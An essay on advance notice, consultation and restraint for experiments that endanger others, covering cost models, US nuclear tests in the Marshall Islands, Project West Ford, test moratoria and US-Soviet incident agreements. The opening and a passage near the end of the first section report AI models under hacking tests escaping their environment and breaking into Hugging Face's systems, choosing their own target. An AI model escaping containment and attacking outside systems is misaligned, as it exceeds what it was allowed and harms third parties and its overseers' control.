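# Advance notice and restraint for experiments that endanger other parties' systems or people

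## What advance notice and restraint do, and when parties have reason to agree to them

In July 2026, the American company OpenAI was testing AI models for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*.

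Experiments that endanger outsiders are much older than AI. States have tested nuclear weapons near fishing grounds and fired missiles that other states might take for an attack. The *experimenter* is the state, firm or research group that runs such a test, and the *affected party* is the one whose systems, property or safety the test endangers. The experimenter can warn the affected party or hold back.

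Six practices recur, listed here roughly from least to most burdensome for the experimenter. *Advance notice* is a warning, before a planned experiment, to those it may endanger or alarm. *Incident notice* is a warning, after something has gone wrong, to those it has harmed or may still harm. It is usually harder to give than advance notice because it is also an admission. *Consultation* means talks before the experiment in which the affected party can object to it but not forbid it. *Consent* adds the power to forbid it. *Restraint* means not carrying out an experiment, or limiting its place, size, timing or method, because of the danger to others. A *moratorium* is a declared halt to a whole kind of test, and may be unilateral, conditional or temporary. The order has exceptions. For example, postponing a test by a day is restraint, but it is less of a burden than six months of talks.

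Lawyers have argued most about whether a state must only consult its neighbours or must also obtain their consent. In 1957 the tribunal in the *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)*, a dispute over shared water, reasoned that a duty to obtain prior agreement would give the other state a veto that it could use arbitrarily. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts rules for states, took the same view in its 2001 articles on hazardous activities that cause harm across borders. Under these articles, states must consult in good faith. If the talks fail, the state planning the activity may go ahead, but it must still take its neighbour's interests into account.

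### Three jobs for a notice

The oldest use of advance notice is to let others protect themselves. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to tell shipping about a minefield in its waters or to warn the British warships heading into it. IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) gives the court's grounds, which include "elementary considerations of humanity". A ship's captain needs to know where and when the danger will be. For a planned test, the experimenter usually provides this by publishing a *danger area*, a zone of sea, air or space that others are told to avoid.

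A notice can also stop others from mistaking a test for an attack. A radar crew watching a missile climb may be unable to tell whether it carries a warhead, and the danger is that their government will respond as if it does. The notice needs to give the launch site, time and direction, and to be sent early enough to reach the crew before the launch. The crew also needs some reason to believe the sender. Diplomats call this kind of exchange a *confidence-building measure*, a step that lowers the risk of misreading another party without limiting its forces.

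Notice can also tell a victim who is responsible. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face only suspected that a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) was behind the attack, according to a post by its co-founder Clement Delangue quoted in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (Gokmen, 2026). A victim who doesn't know the source doesn't know whom to ask for technical details, whom to bill, or whether the intruder plans to return. Incident notice can identify the responsible party as well as advance notice can, but it comes too late to prevent the first damage. A notice may also serve one purpose and not another. For example, declaring a danger area at sea without stating its purpose keeps ships away but tells a radar crew very little.

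### What notice is worth

A small cost model shows when a warning is worth giving. Let the experiment be worth B to the experimenter. Without a warning, the affected party suffers a loss L with probability p₀. With one, it takes precautions that cost it c, and the probability falls to p₁. Giving notice costs the experimenter d, which covers the message, any delay and whatever the notice gives away. Going ahead silently then costs the two parties together p₀L on average, and going ahead with notice costs them p₁L + c + d. Notice is worthwhile for the pair when

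(p₀ − p₁)L > c + d

and holding off is best for the pair when the experiment is worth less than the cheaper way of running it:

B < min(p₀L, p₁L + c + d).

The notice condition is close to the test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed for negligence, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent.

Suppose an accident would cause a loss of L = 100, with probability p₀ = 0.2 without notice and p₁ = 0.05 with notice and precautions. Precautions cost c = 2, and giving notice costs d = 3. Without notice, the two parties' combined expected loss is 20. With notice, their combined expected cost is 10, made up of 5 in expected loss, 2 for precautions and 3 for notice. For an experiment worth 15, each party's outcome is as follows.

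| | Go ahead silently | Go ahead with notice | Hold off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Affected party | −20 | −7 | 0 |
| Both together | −5 | 5 | 0 |

So this experiment should go ahead with notice but not without it. An experiment worth 8 should not go ahead even with notice.

An experimenter that bears none of L (the top row) gains 15 by staying silent and 12 by warning, so it stays silent. It would stay silent and go ahead even for a benefit of 1, though the affected party would expect to lose 20. With a warning, the affected party still expects to lose 7. A right of consent would protect it, because it could refuse unless the experimenter paid it at least 7, and the experimenter could pay up to 12 without ending up worse off. But a party with a veto can also hold out for nearly the whole 12, or refuse out of spite, which is what worried the Lake Lanoux tribunal.

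### When both sides run experiments

Suppose now that each party runs such experiments and endangers the other about equally. Each gains 13 from the other's notice (15 less in expected losses, minus 2 for precautions) and loses 3 by giving its own. If both give notice, each is 10 better off than if neither does. A party that stays silent while the other gives notice gains 13. If the parties face this choice only once, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, but if both stay silent, both are worse off than if both had given notice.

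Repetition helps because each side now has something to withhold. Let each party give notice until the other fails to do so once, and then never again. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, calls this the grim strategy and shows how to find the point at which it works. Write δ for the discount factor, the weight a party gives to the next round relative to the present one. Giving notice for ever is worth 10/(1 − δ). A single silent test is worth 13, with nothing afterwards. Notice therefore holds if

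10/(1 − δ) ≥ 13, that is, δ ≥ 3/13, or about 0.23.

That threshold is low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that δ can also stand for the probability that the parties meet again, so on these figures a one-in-four chance of another round is enough. Rasmusen's textbook payoffs, where cooperation earns 5 a round and a single betrayal earns 10, require a δ of at least 0.5.

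Agreements to hold off are harder to keep than agreements to warn. Suppose each party's experiment is worth 8 to it, but both parties would be better off if neither experimented. A party that breaks a mutual halt with a silent test gains 8 at once. If both then test silently forever, each gains 8 and loses 20 every round, a net loss of 12, so the halt survives only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.4. The halt is harder to sustain if the parties would keep warning each other after it collapsed, because each would then have a net loss of only 2 a round, and δ would have to be at least 0.8.

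The threshold of 3/13 also has two weaknesses. First, if both sides know which test will be the last, neither has a selfish reason to announce it, so neither has a reason to announce the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier test. In practice, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, people in long games of known length tend to cooperate until the last few rounds. Second, it is also an equilibrium for neither side ever to give notice. Rasmusen stresses that an endlessly repeated game can support almost any pattern of behaviour, so the threshold marks when notice can last but does not guarantee that anyone will start giving it.

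Mistakes are probably the bigger practical worry. A lost message looks just like a broken promise, and under permanent retaliation one lost message ends all notice for good. Tit-for-tat, in which each party copies the other's last move, is gentler, but a single slip can still leave the parties taking turns staying silent for a long time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if two such players err at any constant rate, however small, their average payoff over a long game falls to that of two players choosing at random, which here is 5 a round instead of 10. The usual remedy is to forgive some lapses. A formula by Per Molander, reproduced in the same entry, gives the most forgiveness a party can safely show when slips are rare. With these payoffs it comes to ten lapses in thirteen, so equal parties to a notification agreement can safely forgive most missed messages.

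### When only one side does

This holds only if both sides have notices to withhold. A fishing crew downwind of a nuclear test site has none, because it runs no nuclear tests. Each notice to the crew lowers the experimenter's payoff by 3 and brings nothing in return, so the experimenter does better by staying silent at every discount factor.

The legal scholar George Fletcher built a theory of compensation on this difference. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) compares two aircraft sharing the same sky, which put each other at roughly equal risk, with an aircraft and the people beneath it, who pose no danger to the pilot. Fletcher argues that a person hurt by a one-sided risk has a right to compensation even if the activity does more good than harm overall. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason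 for that principle and gives more weight to which party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from it. The two views will mostly lead to the same conclusion about an unannounced experiment, because people can't avoid a risk they haven't heard about and the experimenter usually gets the benefit. They differ when a test also benefits the people it endangers, as research into security flaws may.

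Treaties show the same divide. Mitchell and Keilbach argue in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design* (2003) that states that harm each other symmetrically tend to build narrow agreements based on reciprocity within that one issue. Where the harm flows one way, as between upstream and downstream states, the victims have to bring in something else, such as threats or payments. In the model, an affected party could profitably pay up to 13 for a notice that costs 3. But it seems unfair for people to have to buy warnings about other people's experiments, and they can't offer to pay for a warning about a test they have never heard of. The incentive to give notice then has to come from liability, law or reputation.

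Liability shifts L back to the experimenter. Under strict liability, which courts reserve mainly for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, the experimenter pays for harm however careful it was. Its expected bill is 20 if it stays silent and 8 if it gives notice, so it gives notice. It also drops experiments worth less than 8, which is close to the correct cut-off of 10. The difference is the cost of precautions, which the affected party still bears unless damages cover it. Under negligence, the more common rule, the experimenter pays only if it took too little care. If a court accepts notice as sufficient care, the experimenter has a reason to warn others but little reason to hold back, because it spends 3 on notice, owes nothing, and gains from every experiment worth more than 3.

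Liability alone can discourage experimenters from giving the notice that would establish their responsibility, for two reasons. The first is that an experimenter may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) discusses this problem when comparing liability with regulation and taxes. On the numbers above, an experimenter with assets below 20 saves less in expected damages by giving notice than the notice costs, so it stays silent. The second reason is that a notice identifies its sender. If victims of a silent experiment trace the culprit less than 40% of the time, silence is cheaper than notice even for an experimenter that can pay in full.

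A legal duty to warn avoids part of this difficulty by penalizing silence, whether or not harm follows. An expected penalty of just over 3 would be enough. International law includes such a duty but mostly lacks the penalty. *Prior Notification and Water Rights* describes prior notification as a norm of customary law, binding on states without a treaty, and argues that states owe it to local communities as well as to governments. The United Nations articles also require the state planning the activity to delay its decision for up to six months while the other side replies.

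Reputation can restrain an experimenter only if other people can withhold something it values. Rasmusen describes a one-sided prisoner's dilemma between a seller, who can cheat on quality, and a buyer, whose only defence is to stop buying. That defence keeps the seller honest if the buyer's business is worth enough to the seller. The fishing crew buys nothing from the navy that runs the test, so customers, allies or voters have to punish the navy instead. If their goodwill is worth v a round to the experimenter and they withdraw it for good after one silent test, the experimenter will keep giving notice when δv ≥ 3. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, v must be at least 3.3 if they always find out about a silent test. If they find out only when harm follows, which happens one time in five, v must be about 4.7.

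### What the model omits

The model counts secrecy only as part of d, though it may be the largest part for weapons programmes or commercial research. Once d passes 13, notice is no longer worthwhile for the pair. Even then, an experiment run without notice is justified only if it is worth more than 20. Below that, the pair does best if the experimenter holds off. The United Nations articles are less strict and let a state withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, provided it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can.

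The model leaves out false notices. An experimenter could announce tests that never take place, and the affected party would lose 2 on precautions each time. Precautions are still worth taking as long as more than about 13% of notices are genuine. Deception is far more dangerous where the notice is meant to prevent a false alarm, and no value of c captures that danger. A state planning an attack could announce it as a test, and a recipient that believed every notice would be less prepared to respond.

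The model also assumes that the experimenter knows p₀ and knows whom it endangers. An experimenter that puts both probabilities at a tenth of their true value will sincerely conclude that a notice costing the pair 5 would prevent only 1.5 of harm. The 2001 articles partly address this by letting a state that has received no notice, but has documented grounds for concern, demand that the risk be looked at again. That state can also ask for the activity to stop for a reasonable period during the talks that follow. A state that identifies an endangered neighbour only after work has begun must notify it then. Fletcher would excuse the experimenter from paying for harm that nobody could have foreseen. OpenAI could hardly have sent Hugging Face advance notice, since its models found their own way out and chose their own target. In such cases the experimenter can still limit the test beforehand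 and send incident notice quickly once it knows what has happened.

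## Nuclear tests and the people downwind, 1946 to 1974

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in and around the Marshall Islands in the central Pacific, which it governed for most of that time as a United Nations trust territory. The islanders ran no tests of their own and had no vote in the US government, so they had nothing to withhold if the United States failed to warn them.

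Before the first two nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, at Bikini Atoll in 1946, the Navy moved the Bikinians to the much smaller Rongerik Atoll. Within months they were starving, as Makhijani (2025) recounts in *Legacy of US nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands*. Makhijani also argues that the islands failed the American military's own standards for a test site. After the first atomic test, in New Mexico in 1945, the chief of radiological safety advised against another test of that size within 240 km of inhabited areas. Rongelap Atoll is 180 km from Bikini. By April 1948, after three tests, the military had concluded that most of the Marshall Islands lacked suitable weather, but it kept testing there for another ten years.

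### What a danger area promised

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of developing American nuclear weapons, warned ships by having a rectangular danger area drawn around the test site. The State Department notified the United Nations, and the Navy published the coordinates in its notices to mariners, which the Japanese authorities reproduced. The first rectangle, around Eniwetok Atoll, dates from December 1947. A later memorandum, *Continuation of the Danger Area surrounding Eniwetok Atoll*, records the Commission asking the State Department to tell all foreign governments that the hazards would continue. In April 1953 the Commission added Bikini, in an announcement that the United Nations circulated as *Bikini Atoll Added to Atomic Proving Ground in Pacific*. The new rectangle measured about 335 miles from east to west and 150 from north to south. The closure was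 open-ended, so captains could not tell from the warning when a bomb would go off.

*Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) says that the area existed mainly to stop other countries from measuring the bombs, and that patrols had authority to sink or shoot down intruders that didn't respond. This history came from the Pentagon and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. An earlier official history, *Castle Series, 1954* (Martin and Rowland, 1982), adds that the area also served as a radiation precaution. A captain could reasonably have taken the notice to mean that the sea outside the line was safe.

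Planners first put the eastern edge of the danger area just short of Rongelap, then moved it further west because the people of Rongelap relied on neighbouring Ailinginae Atoll for fish and breadfruit. They reasoned that a danger area was dangerous by definition, so it could not include places that people lived in or depended on. This kept the islanders' food supply open, but it also meant that planners drew the boundary according to where people lived and got their food, regardless of where fallout might spread.

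The task force running the tests had a separate plan for fallout. It assumed that a cloud more than 24 hours old should be harmless and that in 24 hours the cloud would drift about 500 nautical miles, according to *Protection of Transient Shipping During Operation CASTLE* (1954), a memorandum written in the middle of the test series. The Navy therefore diverted ships from a wide arc reaching 500 nautical miles from the explosion, and patrol planes searched downwind and tried to turn back any vessel they found. But the diversions involved mainly American ships, according to Martin and Rowland, so a foreign fishing boat outside the rectangle was relying on a plane to find it, and a single plane could search a strip only 120 to 200 nautical miles wide.

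### Castle Bravo

The Bravo test, at Bikini on 1 March 1954, was the largest nuclear explosion the United States has set off. The usual figure for its predicted yield is 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, and it contributed a great deal. But Kunkle and Ristvet cite a telegram, sent eleven days before the test, that gave an upper limit of about the actual yield. The designers did not expect a yield that large but wanted safety planners to allow for it.

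Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that a bomb of the expected size would still have contaminated the inhabited atolls. The 7-megaton Union test that April produced a cloud not much smaller than Bravo's. In their view, the main error was in the fallout forecast, which gave too little weight to debris from the stratosphere, where most of the radioactivity ended up.

Other accounts put more blame on the decision to fire. The Arms Control Association states that forecasters judged the winds unfavourable six hours before the test and that the commander, Major General Percy Clarkson, went ahead although fallout was likely to reach inhabited atolls. *The Bravo Accident* also describes a downgraded forecast at midnight, but adds that those at the briefing expected debris to take 12 to 15 hours to reach Rongelap, by which time it would have decayed to safe levels. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that the low-level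 winds carried no significant fallout to the islands. Their case on the physical cause is strong because it fits the photographs of the cloud and the fallout's arrival times, but it is a weaker defence of the decision. After the midnight briefing, the task force ordered its own ships 50 miles further out to sea but left the people of Rongelap where they were. The islanders' leaders had heard in February that there would be tests at Bikini that year, but nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout.

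The task force had other ways to reduce the danger. It had considered dropping the Castle devices from aircraft, which would have greatly cut the fallout, but rejected this partly because drops would have been too inaccurate for the scientists' measurements. The weather was somewhat better on 27 and 28 February, when the device was ready, but Clarkson's orders barred a first test before 1 March. The scientific director, Alvin Graves, later complained about working to a date and said that tests in any future series should be fired when the weather was suitable.

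The bomb went off at 6:45 a.m. Within hours a pale powder was falling on Rongelap, where Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells and told people not to drink the water. On Rongerik, 28 American servicemen had an automatic radiation meter that nobody had trained them to interpret. By 2:50 that afternoon its pen had gone off the scale. The task force doubted the reading because a search plane that should have passed nearby had reported nothing, but the plane had changed its route and never went near Rongerik. Orders for two more air surveys then sat in the command ship's radio room for about 12 hours. The servicemen left on 2 March, the people of Rongelap on 3 March and those of Utirik on 4 March.

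The task force estimated the dose on Rongelap at 130 roentgens, more than 30 times the 3.9 it allowed its own personnel. *The Bravo Accident* counts 239 Marshall Islanders with significant exposures, while Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of overexposed island residents at about 665. Most of the difference comes from the roughly 400 people on Ailuk Atoll, whom the task force decided not to move. It had two ships available and expected the residents to receive a lifetime dose of a little under 20 roentgens, well above the limit for its own personnel. Kunkle and Ristvet concede that this decision may have been wrong.

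Notice after the incident was also poor. On 11 March the Commission announced that the evacuees had been "unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity", but described their removal as a precaution and said there were no burns. Within days many of the people from Rongelap had skin burns and were losing their hair.

The announcement left out a Japanese tuna boat because the task force did not know about it. The Lucky Dragon (Daigo Fukuryu Maru), with a crew of 23, was about 85 miles east of the explosion and roughly 25 miles outside the danger area. Radar searches before the test had missed it. The boat returned to its home port of Yaizu on 14 March, and the international press was carrying the story two days later. At the end of the month the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger area. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died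 in September. Japanese doctors attributed his death to radiation, but American doctors thought his treatment was the more likely cause, pointing to more than 70 blood and plasma transfusions.

Bravo undermines the case that warning made the tests acceptable, because the notice did not protect the fishermen and islanders, who had all stayed outside the published area. Even a US Navy tanker nearly 200 nautical miles away received fallout. A larger danger area would have helped the fishermen, who could have gone elsewhere. It would have done little for the people of Rongelap, who were at home and needed either an evacuation beforehand or no test.

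The task force learned from this. For the next test it declared a danger area nearly eight times the size of the old rectangle, reaching 450 nautical miles from a point near Bikini across a sector that ran from the south-west through north to just south of east. Martin and Rowland also describe more intensive air searches and so many postponements for bad weather that one ship had used up its weather balloons by the fifth test. The larger zone protected ships better, but it also shut fishing crews out of far more of the ocean.

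Japan received much less compensation than it first asked for. The American embassy began with $150,000, according to *Compensation for Japanese Injured in Bikini Incident* (Drumright, 1954). The Japanese foreign ministry put the total damage at just over $7 million, including about $800,000 in direct damage. The rest was mostly lost profits and depressed prices. Harold Stassen, who ran the American foreign aid programme, recommended paying from aid funds without admitting liability. *Bikini Compensation* (Robertson, 1954) reports that a White House coordinating board agreed in November to make up to $2 million available. The United States paid that sum in January 1955 as a gift, "without reference to the question of legal liability". Japanese officials privately thought the United States was liable but chose not to press the point. About three-quarters of the money went to the tuna industry,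 and each fisherman received an average of about $5,500. The people of Rongelap had no foreign ministry to negotiate for them, and Congress did not vote them compensation until 1964.

### The legal dispute of 1955

In March 1954 Earl Jowitt, a former Lord Chancellor, told the House of Lords that the Americans had taken every possible precaution, but he presumed they had no right to warn ships off the high seas. The lawyer Emanuel Margolis developed this objection in the *Yale Law Journal* the next year. He argued that only two kinds of police power limit freedom of the seas: general powers, which come from custom, and special powers, which come from treaties and bind only the parties. In his view, neither covered a warning area of 400,000 square miles. The area interfered with navigation, fishing and flight, and he argued that announcing it could not make it lawful. He also argued that the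 tests broke the United Nations Charter and the agreement under which the United States held the islands in trust, and that they unlawfully polluted the sea and air.

Myres McDougal, a Yale law professor, and Norbert Schlei answered in the same volume. McDougal restated their case in an editorial, *The Hydrogen Bomb Tests and the International Law of the Sea* (McDougal, 1955). They saw the law of the sea as a process in which states make claims on a shared resource and other states accept or reject them. Fishing and navigation are claims like any other. States had long tolerated customs zones, fishery conservation zones and warning areas for naval manoeuvres, all of which limit other people's use of the sea. Each claim was judged by whether it was reasonable between the parties. McDougal thought the closures for the hydrogen bomb tests were reasonable because they were temporary, gave Americans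 no trading or fishing monopoly, and served to prepare the defence of the United States and its allies when no effective arms control existed. In his view, the interference with shipping was "practically nil" and the interference with fishing was slight.

Margolis's absolute freedom is hard to reconcile with the naval exercise areas that states had accepted for decades. McDougal's test accommodates them easily, but its result depends on which harms and benefits are weighed. In the editorial, published more than a year after Bravo, he weighs only the harm of keeping people out of the zone and leaves out the harm of fallout landing on people beyond it. His account of mutual tolerance also works best among states that may one day want to close an area of sea themselves, and neither the islanders nor the crew of the Lucky Dragon was in that position.

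McDougal's approach was closer to what states later adopted. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas requires each state to use the sea with "reasonable regard" for the interests of others. The conference that drafted it couldn't settle whether nuclear tests met that standard and referred the matter to the United Nations General Assembly.

### Needles and a bomb in orbit

An experiment in space could endanger other people's work or property all round the world. In Project West Ford, the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, working for the US military, tried to build an artificial reflector for radio signals. It would release some 480 million hair-thin copper needles, each just under 2 cm long, to form a belt in orbit about 3,500 km up. Military messages could then bounce off the belt if an enemy cut the undersea cables or the natural reflecting layer failed.

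Astronomers objected that the needles would scatter sunlight into optical telescopes and radio noise into radio telescopes. They worried even more that a successful trial would lead to much denser belts that nobody could remove. The laboratory published its plans and calculations before launch so that astronomers could check the likely effect. In August 1961 the International Astronomical Union asked governments to consult it before any such experiment, and not to launch until it was beyond doubt that the experiment would not harm astronomy.

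The second request came close to asking for a right of consent, which the astronomers did not get. The Kennedy administration promised to launch no more belts until scientists had studied the results of the first. A launch in October 1961 failed to spread the needles, but a second, in May 1963, succeeded. Astronomers measured the belt and found it too thin to seriously harm their work. Sunlight pushed most of the needles out of orbit within a few years, as the designers had intended, though some clumps stayed up for decades. Consultation worked fairly well in this case. It gave outsiders the figures in time to argue about them, and it committed the experimenter to a small, short-lived trial before anything larger. It also probably influenced the duty to consult in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

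On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear device, in a test called Starfish Prime, about 400 km above Johnston Island in the Pacific. According to Stassinopoulos (2015), in *The STARFISH Exo-atmospheric, High-altitude Nuclear Weapons Test*, it released about 10²⁹ energetic electrons into the Earth's magnetic field and raised radiation in the inner Van Allen belt, a natural zone of trapped particles, by several orders of magnitude. Seven satellites failed within months, mainly because their solar cells were damaged. Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test, received about 100 times the expected radiation dose. Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime* reports at least six damaged satellites, one of them Soviet, as well as hundreds of failed streetlights and widespread telephone outages in Hawaii. National Geographic's *Why the US once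 set off a nuclear bomb in space* reports that Britain lost its Ariel-1 satellite.

The United States had announced the high-altitude tests, and Hawaiian hotels held rooftop viewing parties. In May President Kennedy had told reporters that James Van Allen, the physicist who discovered the radiation belts, did not expect the tests to affect them. Some predictions were that the new radiation would last only months, but it persisted for years. The experimenter had again misjudged the hazard, though an accurate warning would have helped only some of the satellite owners. Telstar's owners could have delayed its launch. Ariel-1 had been in orbit since April, and its owners could not move it out of the belt or add shielding. The United States could have protected it only by cancelling the test or carrying it out differently.

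### The halt of 1958 and the treaty of 1963

Bravo made nuclear testing a public issue. A Federation of American Scientists newsletter reported that in February 1955 the *Washington Post* was calling for a moratorium on hydrogen bomb tests, policed by international long-range monitoring. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* credits the accident with helping to start the movement that led to the test ban.

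The halt began as separate promises. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing if others did. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a ban were to open in Geneva, and Britain made a similar offer. All three countries hurried to finish tests before then. The Soviet Union fired two more, on 1 and 3 November, after the American halt had begun. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its promise but that the country would hold off testing anyway. The halt lasted almost three years.

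The 1958 testing moratorium had no agreed text, inspections or end date. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to announce any decision to do so in advance. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and Moscow treated this as a Western test. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It began on 1 September and carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest explosion in history. Preparations on that scale must have begun well before the announcement. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests in April 1962. The pause of nearly three years had spared people downwind a great deal of fallout, but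 the Soviet Union's two days' notice gave them no useful protection when it ended.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, was much firmer. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground unless they cause radioactive debris "to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible. A state that sends debris abroad breaks the treaty even if it warned its neighbours beforehand. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

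The rule on debris set no minimum amount, which soon caused trouble. In January 1965 a Soviet underground explosion in Kazakhstan threw out debris that reached Japan. When the United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet Union replied that too little had escaped to count as a violation. American underground tests leaked as well, and neither government had much reason to insist on the strict wording. The rule also did not protect people inside the testing state's own borders, such as those downwind of the Nevada test site. Still, the treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original parties, which declaring danger areas could not have done.

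### Australia and New Zealand against France

France did not sign. After Algeria became independent, France moved its tests to French Polynesia, where it exploded bombs in the atmosphere from 1966 and declared danger areas around the site. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice in May 1973. Australia argued that fallout on its territory violated its sovereignty. It also argued, much as Margolis had, that closing and polluting the high seas infringed the freedom of the seas. France replied that the court had no jurisdiction over its national defence, and refused to appear.

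In June the court ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries while the case continued. France began a new series of tests the next month and held another in the summer of 1974. But in June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground testing once that summer's series was over. The president, the foreign minister and the defence minister repeated this publicly over the following months.

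On 20 December 1974 the court gave judgment in Australia's case, the *Nuclear Tests case* (International Court of Justice, 1974), and in the parallel *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1974). By nine votes to six, it held that these statements bound France. A state can take on a legal obligation by publicly declaring that it will do something, provided it intends to be bound. No other state has to accept the promise or give anything in return. The court inferred France's intention from what its most senior officials had said, and from the fact that they had said it to the whole world. Like a treaty, the obligation rested on good faith, since other states were entitled to rely on what France had told them. The court therefore did not think France had kept the power to change its mind arbitrarily. It concluded that Australia and New Zealand had got what they wanted, so there was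 nothing left to decide.

Four of the dissenting judges objected that Australia had also asked the court to rule the tests unlawful, and that a promise about the future could not take the place of that ruling. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the case, also finds that the court chose not to address whether the tests were illegal. It suggests that France might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling, and that a majority of the judges might have found too little proof that the French tests alone had caused injury. French officials probably did not think they were making a legally binding promise when they described their plans to journalists. The court's approach makes a declared moratorium more dependable for those it protects, but it may also make governments more careful about declaring one, or lead them to attach explicit conditions.

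France kept its promise to stop atmospheric tests and moved its explosions beneath the same atolls. The court did not decide whether a state may lawfully let fallout land on another country, and it awarded nothing to anyone who had been exposed.

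## How the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other, 1971 to 1991

Unlike the islanders and fishermen downwind of their nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union each had something to withhold from the other. Each tested long-range missiles, sent warships and bombers close to the other's forces, and kept crews on watch for the first sign of an attack. In 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, they set up the hot line, a direct link between Washington and Moscow for emergencies. Starting in 1971, they also agreed to warn each other about some of the activities most likely to cause an emergency.

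### Missile launches and nuclear accidents, 1971

The first of these agreements, the Accidents Measures Agreement, came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and the two governments signed it on 30 September 1971. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the Soviet delegation wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches, joint action against attacks by third countries, and limits on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The Americans proposed notices of nuclear accidents, of interference with warning systems, and of missile launches towards the other country. The agreement mostly follows the American list, but it also includes a promise from the Soviet list that each side will maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and improve them as it thinks necessary.

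The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, as published by the U.S. Department of State, requires each party to notify the other in advance of any planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory "in the direction of the other Party". It sets no minimum notice period and doesn't specify what the notice must contain. It also leaves out many tests. For example, Moscow did not have to announce a missile fired from Kazakhstan to Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, because it never left Soviet territory.

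The agreement is stricter about notice of incidents. A party must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The party that owns the weapon must also try to disarm or destroy it. Another article requires immediate notice when a party's missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or shows signs of interference, if that could lead to war. This rule is unusual because the party that detects the problem must give notice, even if the other party caused it. The parties were to use mainly the hot line for urgent messages and could use ordinary diplomatic channels for the rest.

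### Ships and aircraft, 1972

The Soviet navy grew quickly in the 1960s, and Soviet and American ships and aircraft began to harass each other in most of the world's oceans. The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968. That May, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of the aircraft carrier USS Essex, killing the bomber's whole crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The Soviet Union did not accept the invitation to talks until November 1970. The two countries' navy chiefs signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit.

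Advance notice is a small part of the agreement. Each side must give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of anything it plans to do on the high seas that might endanger ships or aircraft. It does so through public notices to mariners and airmen, the same channel the United States had used for its danger areas in the Pacific. A missile test over the ocean counts as a hazard, but the notice only has to give the area and times to avoid and need not mention a missile.

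Most of the agreement is about restraint. Ships must stay well clear of each other. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship. They also may not launch objects towards it or shine searchlights at its bridge, which can blind the crew steering it. Pilots may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. A ship following another to watch it must not embarrass or endanger it. These rules always apply, even if a commander gives a warning first.

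The 1972 agreement sets no minimum distance between ships and covers submarines only when they are on the surface. It originally covered only military vessels, but a 1973 protocol also banned simulated attacks on civilian ships. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to commanders, also prohibits harmful uses of lasers and deliberate interference with communications, which the 1972 text did not mention.

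After an incident, the two navies communicate directly through the naval attachés at their embassies. Under the 2008 instruction, a commander reports a possible violation promptly, so that the Navy can raise it with the Russian attaché soon after it happens, and sends a full written report within 15 working days. The instruction describes video as by far the most convincing evidence. It also says that exchanges through the attachés are not diplomatic protests and that officers should not call them that. The two navies meet once a year to review the accumulated cases.

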